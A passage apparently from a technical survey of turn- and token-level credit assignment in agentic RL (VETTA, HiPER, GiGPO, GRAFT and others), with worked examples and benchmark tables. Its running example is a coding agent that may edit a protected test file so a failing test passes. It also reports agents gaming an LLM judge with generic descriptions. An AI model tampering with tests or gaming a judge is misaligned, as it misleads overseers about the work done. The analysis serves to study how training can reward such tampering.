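New data would correct the critic's error about edits more easily than its error about reports. As edits become common, the critic learns from their failures that an edit is worth only 0.2. The value before the choice also falls towards 0.2, because the agent now edits nearly every time. But a report with a predicted value of 0.1 still gets a slightly negative advantage, about −0.015 on average, and there are now too few reports to correct that prediction.

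Setting $\lambda = 1$ removes this bias but brings back the noise from the rest of the episode. If all 100 turns share one parameter, as in the earlier example, the agent needs about 420 episodes to reach a signal-to-noise ratio of 1 with this critic, compared with 311 for GRPO.

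## How do hierarchical schemes divide credit between plans, turns and tokens?

A turn-level critic cannot distinguish between the tokens in a response, while a token-level critic has to make a separate prediction for each token. Hierarchical schemes estimate advantages at more than one level and combine them in a single update.

*ArCHer* (Zhou, Zanette and colleagues, 2024) was an early hierarchical scheme for language models. It learns values for whole utterances and uses them to guide a lower-level policy that generates the tokens. *Hybrid Advantage Estimation with Unified Critic for VLM Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes such models as complex and computationally demanding. Several newer schemes keep PPO's policy and critic and mainly change how advantages are computed from the critic's predictions.

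### Passing a turn's credit down to its tokens

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VAGEN*, trained a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model on five kinds of visual task. Their *Bi-Level GAE* runs GAE twice. The first pass runs over turns and produces one advantage per turn. The second runs backwards through the tokens of each response, starting with the turn's advantage at the last token. For a response of $L$ tokens,

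$$\hat A_{t,L} = \hat A_t^{\text{turn}}, \qquad \hat A_{t,j} = \delta_{t,j} + \gamma\lambda\,\hat A_{t,j+1} \quad (j < L),$$

where $\delta_{t,j}$ is the change in the critic's prediction across token $j$, less a small penalty for drifting from the original model.

The token-level $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ determine how much of a turn's advantage reaches its earlier tokens. If $\gamma = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.99$, the first token of a 300-token turn receives only 5% of it.

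Suppose the honest report has only three tokens. The first is the reasoning, which raises the value from 0.62 to 0.74. The second names the command and raises the value to 0.8. The third closes the response and leaves the value unchanged. *VAGEN*'s formula for the turn-level pass uses the critic's predictions at the end of each response, when the value is already 0.8. With an exact critic, the turn-level advantage therefore contains only later luck and averages zero. The token-level pass credits the decision. With $\gamma = \lambda = 1$, it gives the reasoning +0.18, the command +0.06 and the closing token 0, apart from that luck. Neither pass counts the change in value across the last token, so a commitment made there would get no credit.

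Wang and colleagues found that Bi-Level GAE alone brought significant but inconsistent gains, and that training could become unstable without frequent, accurate intermediate rewards. Their full method raised the average score from 0.76 to 0.82, but it also rewarded correct descriptions of the scene, as judged by a language model. On the one task without this extra reward, reproducing images as SVG code, Bi-Level GAE raised the score from 0.78 to 0.79.

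The agents also learned generic descriptions that earned reward from the judge without reflecting the scene. This was especially noticeable with Bi-Level GAE, and Wang and colleagues take it as evidence that the method maximizes reward effectively. If the scorer at turn 80 gave the forbidden edit a higher score, we should expect that same effectiveness to make the agent less honest.

*FACTOR* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2026) multiplies a turn's advantage by a separate weight for each token of the executable command. The weights are never negative and average 1. For example, weights of 0.5, 2 and 0.5 on a three-token command would change a turn advantage of +0.18 to +0.09, +0.36 and +0.09. The average stays at +0.18, and no token's advantage can have the opposite sign to the turn's, so the weights cannot correct a turn advantage whose sign is wrong.

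### Mixing both levels with a single critic

HyGAE, the method of Zhang and colleagues, takes a weighted average of the two advantages:

$$\hat A_{t,j} = \alpha\,\hat A_t^{\text{turn}} + (1-\alpha)\,\hat A_{t,j}^{\text{token}}.$$

The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. The turn-level and token-level policy gradients therefore have the same form and differ only in the advantage that multiplies each token's term. With true advantages, the two gradients have the same expected value, and so does any weighted average of them.

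The proof requires the two levels to discount rewards equally, so the discount for a turn must be $\gamma^L$, where $\gamma$ is the discount per token and $L$ is the number of tokens in the response. Then the value just before a response is the same whether the next action is a token or the whole response, so one critic can be used for both levels. The condition always holds when $\gamma = 1$. With 300-token responses and $\gamma = 0.999$, the discount per turn would have to be about 0.74.

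Zhang and colleagues say that the turn-level part avoids excessive discounting across reasoning tokens. If their condition holds, this benefit must come from applying $\lambda$ once per turn instead of at every token, because it cannot come from $\gamma$.

They also derive a smaller upper bound on bias for the turn-level estimator than for the token-level one, but a larger upper bound on variance. The two bias bounds are equal at $\gamma = 1$. The larger variance bound does not prove that the turn-level estimator's actual variance is higher.

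Their experiments varied $\alpha$, which sets the mixture in both the advantage and the critic's training target:

| $\alpha$ | Sokoban | FrozenLake | Robot-arm tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (token only) | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 1 (turn only) | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.25 |

An equal mix was best on every task, but the mixture alone does not easily explain why scores on the robot-arm tasks drop from perfect to 0.73 on either side of it. Results also varied considerably between runs, with a standard deviation on Sokoban of 0.21 for token-level PPO and 0.07 for HyGAE. The figures for $\alpha = 1$ equal the scores Wang and colleagues published for their turn-level baseline on all three tasks, so they probably come from those earlier runs. If so, they do not show how HyGAE's own code performs at $\alpha = 1$.

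Training on Sokoban collapsed when Zhang and colleagues gave the critic the same target return for every token in a turn, and also when they removed the critic.

### Centering token credit within a response

VETTA, the method of Chen and colleagues, uses the turn-level advantage to set the average credit for a response and token-level advantages only to redistribute credit within it. Its critic has a shared body and two output layers, or *heads*. The turn head predicts the return once, just before the response, and the token head predicts it before each token.

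The heads have different targets because VETTA discounts by 0.95 per turn at turn level and not at all at token level. Just before the decision at turn 80, which comes 20 turns before the final reward, the exact values are $0.62 \times 0.95^{20} \approx 0.22$ at turn level and 0.62 at token level. HyGAE's condition fails here, so a single prediction could not match both.

GAE runs separately at each level. VETTA then subtracts the average token advantage in the response:

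$$\hat A_{t,j} = \hat A_t^{\text{turn}} + \alpha\Big(\hat A_{t,j}^{\text{token}} - \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\hat A_{t,i}^{\text{token}}\Big).$$

The terms in the large brackets sum to zero over the response, so the average advantage of its tokens equals the turn-level advantage. PPO's usual clipping then applies to each token separately.

The three-token report shows why this matters. VETTA sets $\gamma = \lambda = 1$ at the token level, so a token's advantage is the final reward minus the value just before that token. The table uses exact token values and $\alpha = 1$. For simplicity, it leaves out turn-level discounting and sets the turn advantage to its true value of +0.18.

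| | Reasoning | Command | Closing token | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value before the token | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.80 | |
| Token advantage if the episode succeeds | +0.38 | +0.26 | +0.20 | +0.28 |
| Token advantage if it fails | −0.62 | −0.74 | −0.80 | −0.72 |
| Centered token advantage, either way | +0.10 | −0.02 | −0.08 | 0 |
| Turn advantage plus centered token advantage | +0.28 | +0.16 | +0.10 | +0.18 |
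| Direct sum if the episode succeeds | +0.56 | +0.44 | +0.38 | +0.46 |
| Direct sum if it fails | −0.44 | −0.56 | −0.62 | −0.54 |

Direct addition penalizes every token of an honest report that happens to fail, even though the turn-level advantage is correct. Centering cancels the final reward, which adds the same amount to every token in the response. An equal mix like HyGAE's would halve each direct sum if its token-level calculation also used $\gamma = \lambda = 1$, so the final reward would still affect the whole response.

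Centered advantages are easy to misread. Chen and colleagues examined a successful ALFWorld episode in which the response that picked up a book had a turn advantage of +2.35, on a scale where success earns 10. Within that response, the word "take" had a centered advantage of +0.18 and the word "from" had −0.70. The negative value means that the critic's prediction just before "from" was higher than its average over the response, not that "from" was a mistake. As Chen and colleagues point out, the calculation does not measure what would happen if the agent replaced one token.

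Centering also changes how much credit each token receives on average. The mean that VETTA subtracts includes predictions from later in the response, which depend on the token being judged, so it is not a baseline that leaves the expected gradient unchanged. If the critic is exact, there is no discounting and all responses have $L$ tokens, token $j$ ends up with an average weight of

$$1 + \alpha\,\frac{L-j}{L}$$

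on its true advantage. The 1 comes from the turn-level advantage and the rest from the centered part. With 300 tokens and $\alpha = 3$, the weight is 3.9 for a choice made at token 10 and 1.1 for one made at token 290. The extra credit therefore goes mostly to early reasoning, with little for a command at the end. The sign of each token's average push remains correct.

Turn-level discounting would alter this balance in long episodes. In a 100-turn episode, it reduces the turn advantage to 36% of its undiscounted size at turn 80 and to 0.6% at turn 1. The centered token advantage does not shrink, so in early turns it would outweigh the turn advantage it is meant to adjust. Chen and colleagues tested VETTA on tasks with limits of 15 or 50 turns, where the effect is smaller.

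### Testing the parts of VETTA

Chen and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the shopping tasks of WebShop with several combinations of policy advantage and critic training:

| Advantage used for the policy | Targets used for the critic | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Turn plus centered token | Both levels | 72.8% |
| Turn plus uncentered token | Both levels | 55.0% |
| Token only | Both levels | 67.4% |
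| Turn only | Both levels | 59.8% |
| Token only | Token level | 44.8% |
| Turn only | Turn level | 68.0% |

Centering raises success by 17.8 points over direct addition. Both runs used $\alpha = 3$, which triples the noise that direct addition introduces from the final reward, so direct addition was likely to do badly in this comparison.

The lead over the turn-only control is only 4.8 points. With 500 test tasks, sampling error alone would give that difference a standard error of about three points if the two results were independent. It is also unclear why training the critic at both levels raised the token-only policy's score by 22.6 points but lowered the turn-only policy's by 8.2. The second target may help one kind of prediction and interfere with the other, or two training runs with the same settings might differ by this much.

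We cannot tell, because each row of the comparison reports one training run, tested with one random seed for sampling answers. VETTA's main WebShop result, 73.8% with a standard deviation of 1.1 points, uses three sampling seeds, but all with the same trained model. The standard deviation therefore measures how much results vary when the same model is retested, not how much they would vary if training were repeated.

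The choice of $\alpha$ is another source of uncertainty. On WebShop, VETTA's success rate rose from 59.7% at $\alpha = 1$ to 65.7% at 2 and 73.8% at 3. The result at $\alpha = 1$ is lower than that of the turn-only control. On ALFWorld, success fell from 91.9% to 89.1% and 79.8% for the same values of $\alpha$. Chen and colleagues suggest that actions in ALFWorld give clearer feedback about each turn, while the wording of searches matters more on WebShop.

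In VETTA's comparison of critic designs on WebShop, the shared critic with two heads reached 72.8%, compared with 65.0% for a shared critic with one head and 58.4% for two separate critics. The one-head result is only weak evidence against HyGAE's single critic, because VETTA's discount settings gave that head two conflicting targets at the start of each response, whereas HyGAE's condition makes the two values equal there.

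VETTA's critic keeps only the first two of the pretrained text model's 28 layers. On ALFWorld, this cut the critic's median time per training step from 152.0 to 19.7 seconds, or 87%. On WebShop, the time fell from 92.2 to 7.9 seconds, or 91%, although those two runs used different machines. The full-size critic had taken up 26% to 28% of each training step, so speeding it up could shorten the step by no more than that. Agents trained with the two-layer critic also had a higher average success rate on both benchmarks than those trained with the 28-layer critic, again with one trained model per setting.

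### Adding a level for plans

A coding agent may spend thirty turns pursuing one subgoal, such as getting a particular test to pass. *HiPER* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes such subgoals explicit and gives them their own advantages. At every turn, a single language model writes KEEP or SWITCH, then its current subgoal, then an action. It copies the previous subgoal after KEEP and writes a new one after SWITCH.

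The SWITCH decisions divide an episode into segments, each with one subgoal. HiPER's critic has two heads. $V^{\text{high}}(s)$ is the expected return when the agent is about to choose a new subgoal, and $V^{\text{low}}(s,o)$ is the expected return when it is about to act under subgoal $o$.

The *execution advantage* judges actions. Its prediction error at turn $t$ is

$$\delta_t^{\text{low}} = r_t + \gamma V' - V^{\text{low}}(s_t, o_t),$$

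where $V'$ is the critic's value for the next turn. If that turn continues the same subgoal, $V'$ is $V^{\text{low}}(s_{t+1}, o_t)$. If the next turn starts a new subgoal, it is $V^{\text{high}}(s_{t+1})$. GAE adds up these errors only until the end of the segment, so this boundary value is the link between one segment and the next.

The *planning advantage* judges subgoals and treats a whole segment as one long step. For a segment that starts at turn $b$ and lasts $n$ turns, the prediction error is

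$$\delta^{\text{high}} = \sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\gamma^i r_{b+i} + \gamma^n V^{\text{high}}(s_{b+n}) - V^{\text{high}}(s_b),$$

and GAE then runs from segment to segment.

The *switching advantage* judges the choice between KEEP and SWITCH. Let $q_t$ be 1 for SWITCH and 0 for KEEP, and let $\beta_t$ be the probability of SWITCH. The advantage is

$$\hat A_t^{\text{switch}} = (q_t - \beta_t)\big(V^{\text{high}}(s_t) - V^{\text{low}}(s_t, o_{t-1})\big).$$

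SWITCH becomes more probable if the critic expects a new subgoal to do better than the old one.

HiPER applies each advantage to the text of the decision it evaluates. On a KEEP turn, the copied subgoal receives no update because the model made no new choice there. Every token of an action gets the same advantage.

### When the decision falls inside a long subgoal

Suppose the coding agent chooses a subgoal at turn 61 and follows it until turn 90. Half the time it chooses "make every test pass", after which it edits the test file with probability 0.5. Otherwise it chooses "find out why the test fails" and edits with probability 0.1. Overall it still edits 30% of the time, and the value before the subgoal is chosen is still 0.62. With $\gamma = 1$, the true advantages are:

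| Subgoal | Value under the subgoal | Planning advantage | Execution advantage of a report | Execution advantage of an edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make every test pass | 0.50 | −0.12 | +0.30 | −0.30 |
| Find out why the test fails | 0.74 | +0.12 | +0.06 | −0.54 |

HiPER can therefore discourage both the edit and the plan that made it likely. With exact critics, the execution estimates match the table in every episode. The calculation stops at turn 90, where the boundary value is 0.8 after a report and 0.2 after an edit, so luck in the final score at turn 100 doesn't affect the estimates. If the same subgoal lasted until turn 100, no boundary would exclude this luck. With $\lambda = 0.95$, the final prediction error would then have a weight of 0.36 at turn 80, as in ordinary GAE.

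The planning estimate is noisier. Ignoring luck after turn 90, both subgoals get +0.18 if the agent later reports and −0.42 if it edits. "Make every test pass" is the worse plan, but the agent reports in half of its episodes, and those episodes reinforce it. Its true advantage of −0.12 shows up only in the average over many episodes. A longer segment usually contains more decisions, and each one adds noise to the credit for the subgoal.

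The link at the boundary makes the critic especially important. Suppose the critic predicts 0.9 instead of 0.2 after an edit, including at turn 91. Under "make every test pass", the edit would then have an execution advantage of +0.40. Setting $\lambda = 1$ would not fix this, because the calculation ends at the boundary, before the actual failure at turn 100, which ordinary GAE with $\lambda = 1$ would use.

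The error can disappear only if the critic learns from later failures. HiPER trains $V^{\text{low}}$ towards its own prediction one turn later and $V^{\text{high}}$ towards its own prediction one segment later. In this example, the final reward directly trains the value at turn 91, which then trains the value at turn 61, one segment earlier. The reward therefore reaches turn 61 in fewer steps than if it had to propagate through forty separate turns. It still has to propagate turn by turn from the boundary at turn 91 to the values just after turn 80, unless the critic generalizes between similar states.

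Critic size mattered in one of the settings that Peng and colleagues tested. With a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, using a 0.5-billion-parameter critic instead of one of equal size reduced success on ALFWorld from 95.3% to 87.5%, and on tasks that involve placing two objects from 91.3% to 39.3%. A 7-billion-parameter policy lost only 1.3 points overall with a 1.5-billion-parameter critic.

The switching advantage could help the agent drop a risky subgoal before turn 80. Suppose the agent reaches turn 75 with the subgoal "make every test pass", which has an estimated value of 0.50, while a fresh choice of subgoal has an estimated value of 0.62. If the agent switches with probability 0.1, SWITCH has an advantage of +0.108 and KEEP has −0.012. Both advantages come entirely from the critic's estimates, not directly from the observed reward. But HiPER trains $V^{\text{high}}$ only at turns where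 a new segment begins, so on a KEEP turn the critic has to extrapolate the value of switching.

HiPER's prompt also limits the agent at turn 80 to exactly three blocks, none of them reserved for reasoning. An agent that keeps its subgoal copies it and then writes an action. After a SWITCH, the agent writes a new subgoal, which is the natural place for any written reasoning about whether the edit is allowed.

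### What HiPER's theorems assume

Peng and colleagues prove that their gradient estimate is unbiased if both critics are exact and $\lambda = 1$ at both levels. Their experiments used learned critics and $\lambda = 0.95$. The proof doesn't need $\lambda = 1$, because with exact critics later prediction errors average to zero for any $\lambda$. It does need the critics to be exact, as the example of the overrated edit shows.

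Their variance theorem states that the execution advantage has no higher variance than the ordinary GAE advantage, assuming exact values and $\lambda = 1$ for both methods. It doesn't cover the planning or switching advantages, or the variance of the whole gradient.

In the proof, HiPER's improvement comes from replacing everything after the segment with a boundary value and from using a low-level baseline that takes the subgoal into account. In the example, the variance of the advantage at turn 80 falls from 0.236 with ordinary GAE to 0.061 with HiPER. But the theorem's version of ordinary GAE uses a critic that ignores the subgoal, and its $\lambda = 1$ setting includes all the later randomness in the advantage. Ordinary GAE with $\lambda = 0$ and an exact critic that takes the subgoal as input would also reach 0.061. The theorem therefore does not show that a hierarchy beats a well-tuned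 flat estimator.

### Separating the prompt from the estimator

HiPER changes the agent's prompt as well as its advantages. Peng and colleagues tested the prompt separately by using it to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld with other methods. Under the usual ReAct prompt, the agent is asked to reason and then act at every turn, while under the Plan–Execute prompt it is asked for the switch decision, subgoal and action. GiGPO compares actions taken from the same state.

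| Training method | ReAct prompt | Plan–Execute prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3% | 2.9% |
| GRPO | 71.1% | 69.8% |
| PPO | 68.2% | 81.3% |
| GiGPO | 86.7% | 91.1% |
| HiPER | Not applicable | 95.3% |

The prompt alone raises PPO by 13.1 points, almost half of PPO's 27.1-point gap to HiPER. It does not help GRPO and lowers the untrained model's success, so its benefit depends on training.

The remaining 14.0 points may not come from hierarchical advantages alone, because HiPER also subtracts a small penalty from the reward on every KEEP turn. Peng and colleagues added this penalty to stop the agent from following one subgoal for the whole episode. Without it, HiPER succeeded on 76.6% of tasks, less than PPO's 81.3% with the same prompt. With penalties between 0.1 and 0.5, success ranged from 90.9% to 95.3%, peaking at 0.3.

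The penalty may be necessary because the hierarchical estimator can do little when there is only one segment. It may also help by encouraging the agent to rethink its plan or finish sooner, which could benefit PPO too. Training PPO with the same prompt and penalty would help distinguish these explanations, but Peng and colleagues applied the penalty only to HiPER.

In long episodes, the penalty can also change which action is best. On HiPER's scale, where success earns 10, the report at turn 80 has an expected reward of 8 and the edit has 2. Suppose the edit ends the episode immediately, while the report leads to 20 more turns under the same subgoal. At 0.3 per turn, the penalty subtracts 6 from the report's expected reward, leaving 2, the same as the edit. Both actions would then have an advantage of zero, so even an exact critic would not favor the honest report.

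## Can turn-level advantages be estimated without a critic?

A critic has to predict success in situations that may be rare in its training data, such as just after a forbidden edit. Several methods avoid these predictions by comparing episodes that passed through the same point, or by returning to that point and running the agent again.

### Comparing actions taken from the same state

GRPO compares whole episodes of one task. GiGPO, which Feng, Xue and colleagues introduced in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025), also compares individual actions. Once a group of episodes is complete, the code looks for environment states that occur more than once, either in different episodes or at different times in the same one. Actions taken from the same state form a group. Each action's step-level advantage $A^S$ is the discounted return that followed it minus the group's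 mean, usually divided by the group's standard deviation. *State2State* (2026), which uses GiGPO in some of its experiments, gives the combined advantage as

$$A = A^E + \omega A^S,$$

where $A^E$ is GRPO's episode-level advantage and $\omega$ sets the weight of the step-level part. The grouping needs no extra episodes.

Suppose four episodes in a group of eight reach the same state at turn 80. Three of these agents report the problem and one edits the protected test file. The other four episodes never meet the problem, and three of them succeed. With $\gamma = \omega = 1$, the advantages at turn 80 are:

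| Choice at turn 80 | Final reward | $A^E$ | $A^S$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report (two episodes) | 1 | +0.77 | +1.00 | +1.77 |
| Report (one episode) | 0 | −1.29 | −1.00 | −2.29 |
| Edit (one episode) | 0 | −1.29 | −1.00 | −2.29 |

GiGPO raises the average advantage of a report from +0.09 under GRPO to +0.42, and lowers that of the edit from −1.29 to −2.29. But the honest report that failed gets the same penalty as the edit, because GiGPO still credits each action with everything that happened afterwards.

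GiGPO improves the baseline, but a better baseline alone barely reduces the variance in the earlier example with 100 equally random turns. If each of the eight episodes had reached the state once, at the same distance from the end, $A^S$ would have equalled $A^E$.

Much of GiGPO's benefit may instead come from penalizing detours. Feng and colleagues note that agents often return to the same page or room after an ineffective action. In their WebShop example, one agent opens the wrong product, goes back to the search results and opens the right one, while another clicks through to the next page and fails. Suppose the first agent makes its two choices at turns 3 and 7 and succeeds at turn 10. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the returns are 0.70 for the wrong product, 0.86 for the right one and 0 for the next page, and the step-level advantages are +0.48, +0.91 and −1.39. GiGPO therefore gives the right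 product a higher advantage than the wrong one, although both choices belong to the same successful episode.

GiGPO reduces to GRPO when $\omega = 0$, so comparing the two methods tests GiGPO's step-level part. *ProAS* (Ding, Wan and colleagues, 2026) and *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) both make this comparison. The table shows success rates.

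| Experiment | Model size | ALFWorld: GRPO | ALFWorld: GiGPO | WebShop: GRPO | WebShop: GiGPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | 1.5B | 70.3% | 90.1% | 57.0% | 64.3% |
| Ding and colleagues | 7B | 80.7% | 93.8% | 67.7% | 70.3% |
| Jung and colleagues | 2B | 84.1% | 85.8% | 42.5% | 44.6% |
| Jung and colleagues | 4B | 93.8% | 97.0% | 45.7% | 40.9% |

The effect ranges from a gain of 20 points to a loss of five. Jung and colleagues used newer models that already did well on ALFWorld with GRPO, which left less room for improvement there but does not explain the loss on WebShop.

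### When states differ or never recur

If a state occurs only once, its group has one member and $A^S$ is zero. This usually happens when the state is the complete text history, because two coding agents share a history only until their responses first differ in wording. GiGPO finds matches in ALFWorld and WebShop because it compares only the current environment state, such as a page of search results, and not the agent's earlier observations and actions.

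The ignored history can matter a lot. Ding and colleagues sampled 50 continuations from one fixed ALFWorld state, and the agent succeeded in 82% of them. When they added four useless actions to the history that the agent could read, without changing the environment, success fell to 58%. This was a single case, but it shows that two visits to the same environment state can have quite different values.

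In *Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026), He, Feng and colleagues compared GiGPO's and GRPO's advantages with those from groups of steps in which both the current state and the visible history matched. Both methods' advantages differed noticeably from this reference, and GRPO's differed by much more. Training only on the fully matched steps was impractical because such steps were rare and their groups were small.

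Their method, HGPO, therefore uses several nested groups. The broadest contains all visits to the current state, as in GiGPO. The next contains only visits where the previous state also matches, and so on up to $K$ previous states. HGPO computes an advantage in each group and averages them with weights

$$w_k = \frac{(k+1)^\alpha}{\sum_{j=0}^{K}(j+1)^\alpha}.$$

With $K = 2$ and $\alpha = 1$, the weights are 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, so the narrowest group counts most. A visit that is alone in that group gets an advantage of zero from it, so half the total weight contributes nothing. He and colleagues report that HGPO beat existing methods on ALFWorld and WebShop with models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

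Mismatched histories need not bias the policy gradient, even if they severely bias the advantage estimates, as the HGPO paper argues. If each episode visits the state once and the agent can read its own history, a baseline that mixes different histories still does not depend on the action the agent chooses, so it adds noise rather than bias. HGPO's variance bound is also too optimistic, because it adds the variances of the nested groups' estimates as if they were uncorrelated. These groups share members, and if every history matched, all the estimates would be identical and averaging them would not reduce the variance.

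### Joining episodes into a graph

GiGPO cannot tell the unlucky report from the edit because it judges each action by how its own episode ended. GRAFT, which Yao, Fu and colleagues introduced in *Back to the Definition* (2026), instead averages over all episodes in the group that reached the same next state. It merges the group's episodes into a directed graph, with states as nodes and actions as edges. A node where an episode ended has that episode's reward as its value. The value of any other node $u$ is the average discounted value of the nodes that came next:

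$$\hat V(u) = \frac{1}{n_u}\sum_{u \to v}\gamma\,\hat V(v),$$

where the sum covers all $n_u$ recorded departures from $u$. The code updates these values repeatedly, starting near the endings, until they stop changing. The advantage of an action is then

$$\hat A_t = \gamma \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t).$$

This is the one-step prediction error that PPO uses at $\lambda = 0$, with values from the graph in place of a critic's predictions.

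Suppose that in the four episodes that reached the choice at turn 80, all three reports lead to the same state and the edit leads to another. With $\gamma$ close to 1, the state before the choice has a value of 1/2, the state after a report has a value of 2/3, and the state after the edit has a value of 0. Every report therefore gets an advantage of +0.17, including the one whose episode failed, and the edit gets −0.50.

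This requires the states after the choice to recur too. If each report led to a differently worded state, the value of each of those states would be estimated from a single episode. The advantages would then be +0.5 for the two successful reports and −0.5 for both the failed report and the edit, the same contrast as in GiGPO.

In Yao and colleagues' experiments, the average node had about five departures on ALFWorld and four on WebShop, and over 60% of steps were in groups of two or more. Up to 60% of steps had reward information from only one episode under GiGPO, compared with 20% under GRAFT. Building the graph and calculating the advantages took 0.43% of training time.

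Sharing values between episodes also creates a new risk. Suppose the agent reads "all tests pass" after editing the test file, and the graph merges this state with episodes where other agents properly fixed the code. If nine in ten visits follow a proper fix, and the success rate is 95% after a fix but 20% after an edit, the merged node has a value of $0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.875$, which is higher than the 0.8 after an honest report. The edit would get an advantage of about +0.05 and the report about −0.02, so GRAFT would reinforce editing the file. A critic that associates passing tests with success would produce the same error. GiGPO would not, because it would still compute each edit's advantage from its own final reward.

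GRAFT identifies ALFWorld and WebShop states by the exact text the environment supplies. For search questions, it merges states whose embeddings (numerical summaries of their text) have a cosine similarity above 0.9. Under such a test, two long coding histories that differ only in one forbidden edit could easily be merged.

Cheng and colleagues, who measured how many steps GRPO mislabels, built a similar graph for their method, GraphGPO. According to Yao and colleagues, GraphGPO rewards a state for being few steps from any successful ending. If a single edit succeeded by luck, the state after an edit could therefore look as good as the state after a report. With enough visits to each state, GRAFT's average would still distinguish a 20% chance of success from an 80% chance.

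### What GRAFT's error comparison assumes

Yao and colleagues prove that GRAFT's advantages have a mean squared error no larger than GiGPO's or GRPO's. The first proof assumes that the environment is deterministic, that the only reward comes at the end, and that GRAFT and GiGPO use exact state values while GRPO uses the exact average reward. Under these assumptions, GRAFT's formula is the definition of the advantage, so its error is zero. In the 100-turn example, the average error per turn is 0.235 for GRPO and 0.220 for GiGPO. The proof shows the benefit of having exact values, but it doesn't show that eight episodes are enough to estimate them.

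A second proof, for finite groups, shows that GRAFT has the smallest error if the error in its estimated values, plus the larger of the other two methods' baseline errors, does not exceed the typical spread of returns after an action. In the example, this spread is 0.47 and GRPO's baseline error with eight episodes is 0.17, so the error in GRAFT's values could be as large as 0.30, provided GiGPO's baseline is at least as accurate as GRPO's. If every state occurred only once, the condition could not hold, because GiGPO's baseline would be a single return, and its error would be at least as large as the spread, leaving no room for error in GRAFT's values.

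GRAFT adds two further steps to this calculation. One of them, *Graph GAE*, adds the average prediction errors from one, two or more steps further along the graph, with shrinking weights. According to the formula, this should change nothing, because each node's value is defined as the average over its recorded departures, so the prediction errors of those departures average to zero. The extra terms could be nonzero only where a node is also the end of some episode, or if the code counts repeated edges differently. Graph GAE raised success from 96.1% to 97.2% on ALFWorld and from 80.7% to 81.7% on WebShop, but both differences are within the variation between runs.

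The other step standardizes the advantages within each node. At turn 80 this gives each report +0.58 and the edit −1.73. But if the advantages of two equivalent commands at a routine node differ by 0.02 through luck, standardizing changes them to +1 and −1, which brings back some of the noise from routine turns. Removing the step nevertheless reduced success from 96.1% to 71.3% on ALFWorld and from 80.7% to 72.9% on WebShop. The step may have helped only by making the advantages larger, because the penalty for drifting from the original model does not shrink when the advantages do. Multiplying every advantage by the same constant would test this, but Yao and colleagues do not report such a run.

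The table shows success rates for the complete method. Yao and colleagues took the other methods' figures from earlier papers.

| Task | Model size | GRPO | GiGPO | GraphGPO | GRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 1.5B | 72.8% | 86.7% | 92.7% | 97.4% |
| ALFWorld | 7B | 77.6% | 90.8% | 95.3% | 98.4% |
| WebShop | 1.5B | 56.8% | 65.0% | 78.7% | 82.3% |
| WebShop | 7B | 66.1% | 72.8% | 80.3% | 82.8% |
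| Search questions | 3B | Not reported | 42.1% | 44.0% | 45.2% |
| Search questions | 7B | Not reported | 47.2% | 48.0% | 48.6% |

GRAFT beats GiGPO by 7 to 18 points on the tasks with exact state matches, but by only 1 to 3 points on search questions. Yao and colleagues also reran GiGPO and GraphGPO with newer models. With a 4-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, GiGPO reached 82.0%, GraphGPO 85.9% and GRAFT 95.3%.

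### Restarting from turn 80

A training system that can return to a state can estimate its value even if the state never recurs on its own. VinePPO (2024) did this for reasoning in text by sampling fresh continuations at the boundaries between reasoning steps and using their average reward as the value. Restarting is easy in this setting because the text written so far is the whole state.

To judge the choice at turn 80 this way, we could run $k$ continuations after a report and $k$ after an edit. The standard error of the difference between the two success rates is

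$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{k} + \frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{k}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.32}{k}}.$$

With $k = 8$, the standard error of the difference is 0.2. The true difference is 0.6, so the edit would have the higher estimated value only about 0.15% of the time. Since the agent reports with probability 0.7, the advantage of a report is 0.3 times the difference, or +0.18 with a standard error of 0.06. Each continuation lasts 20 turns, so all 16 take 320 turns and 96,000 generated tokens, equivalent to 3.2 full episodes.

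This test takes little compute for one decision whose position we already know. Applying it to two options at each of the 100 turns would require generating 79,200 turns, or 792 full episodes, for every episode used in training. Small differences also take many continuations to detect. If the options succeeded 65% and 55% of the time, we would need about 190 continuations per option for the difference to reach two standard errors.

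Tree-GRPO (Ji, Ma and colleagues, *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) branches episodes from a shared beginning, so several endings share the same early turns. Jung and colleagues tested a related method, SPO-tree, with eight endings per task. On ALFWorld, it scored much lower than GRPO with a 2-billion-parameter model (57.0% against 84.1%) and slightly lower with a 4-billion-parameter one (92.3% against 93.8%). Its values near the endings were coarse, since a node with two endings below it can only have a value of 0, 0.5 or 1. The tree also branched at fixed points, after the fourth and eighth actions, so a decision at turn 80 would receive the same credit as every other turn in its branch from the ninth onwards.

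### What a restart must restore

Restarting a coding agent from turn 80 requires restoring the transcript, files, running processes and databases as they were at that turn, along with the state of any outside service that could affect the result. If the system restores the transcript but leaves the repository as it was at the end of an episode in which an edit fixed a failing test, the agent would honestly report that the test fails, and the scorer would judge that report against files in which it passes. The continuations after both options must also use the same policy and have the same number of turns remaining.

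A text log cannot replace restoring the state, as the hidden coin flip in Zhang's survey showed. Running both options from the same restored state solves that problem because the hidden factor no longer determines the action. GRAFT's merged "all tests pass" node has a similar problem because the text omits how the agent got there.

### Letting a judge choose where to look

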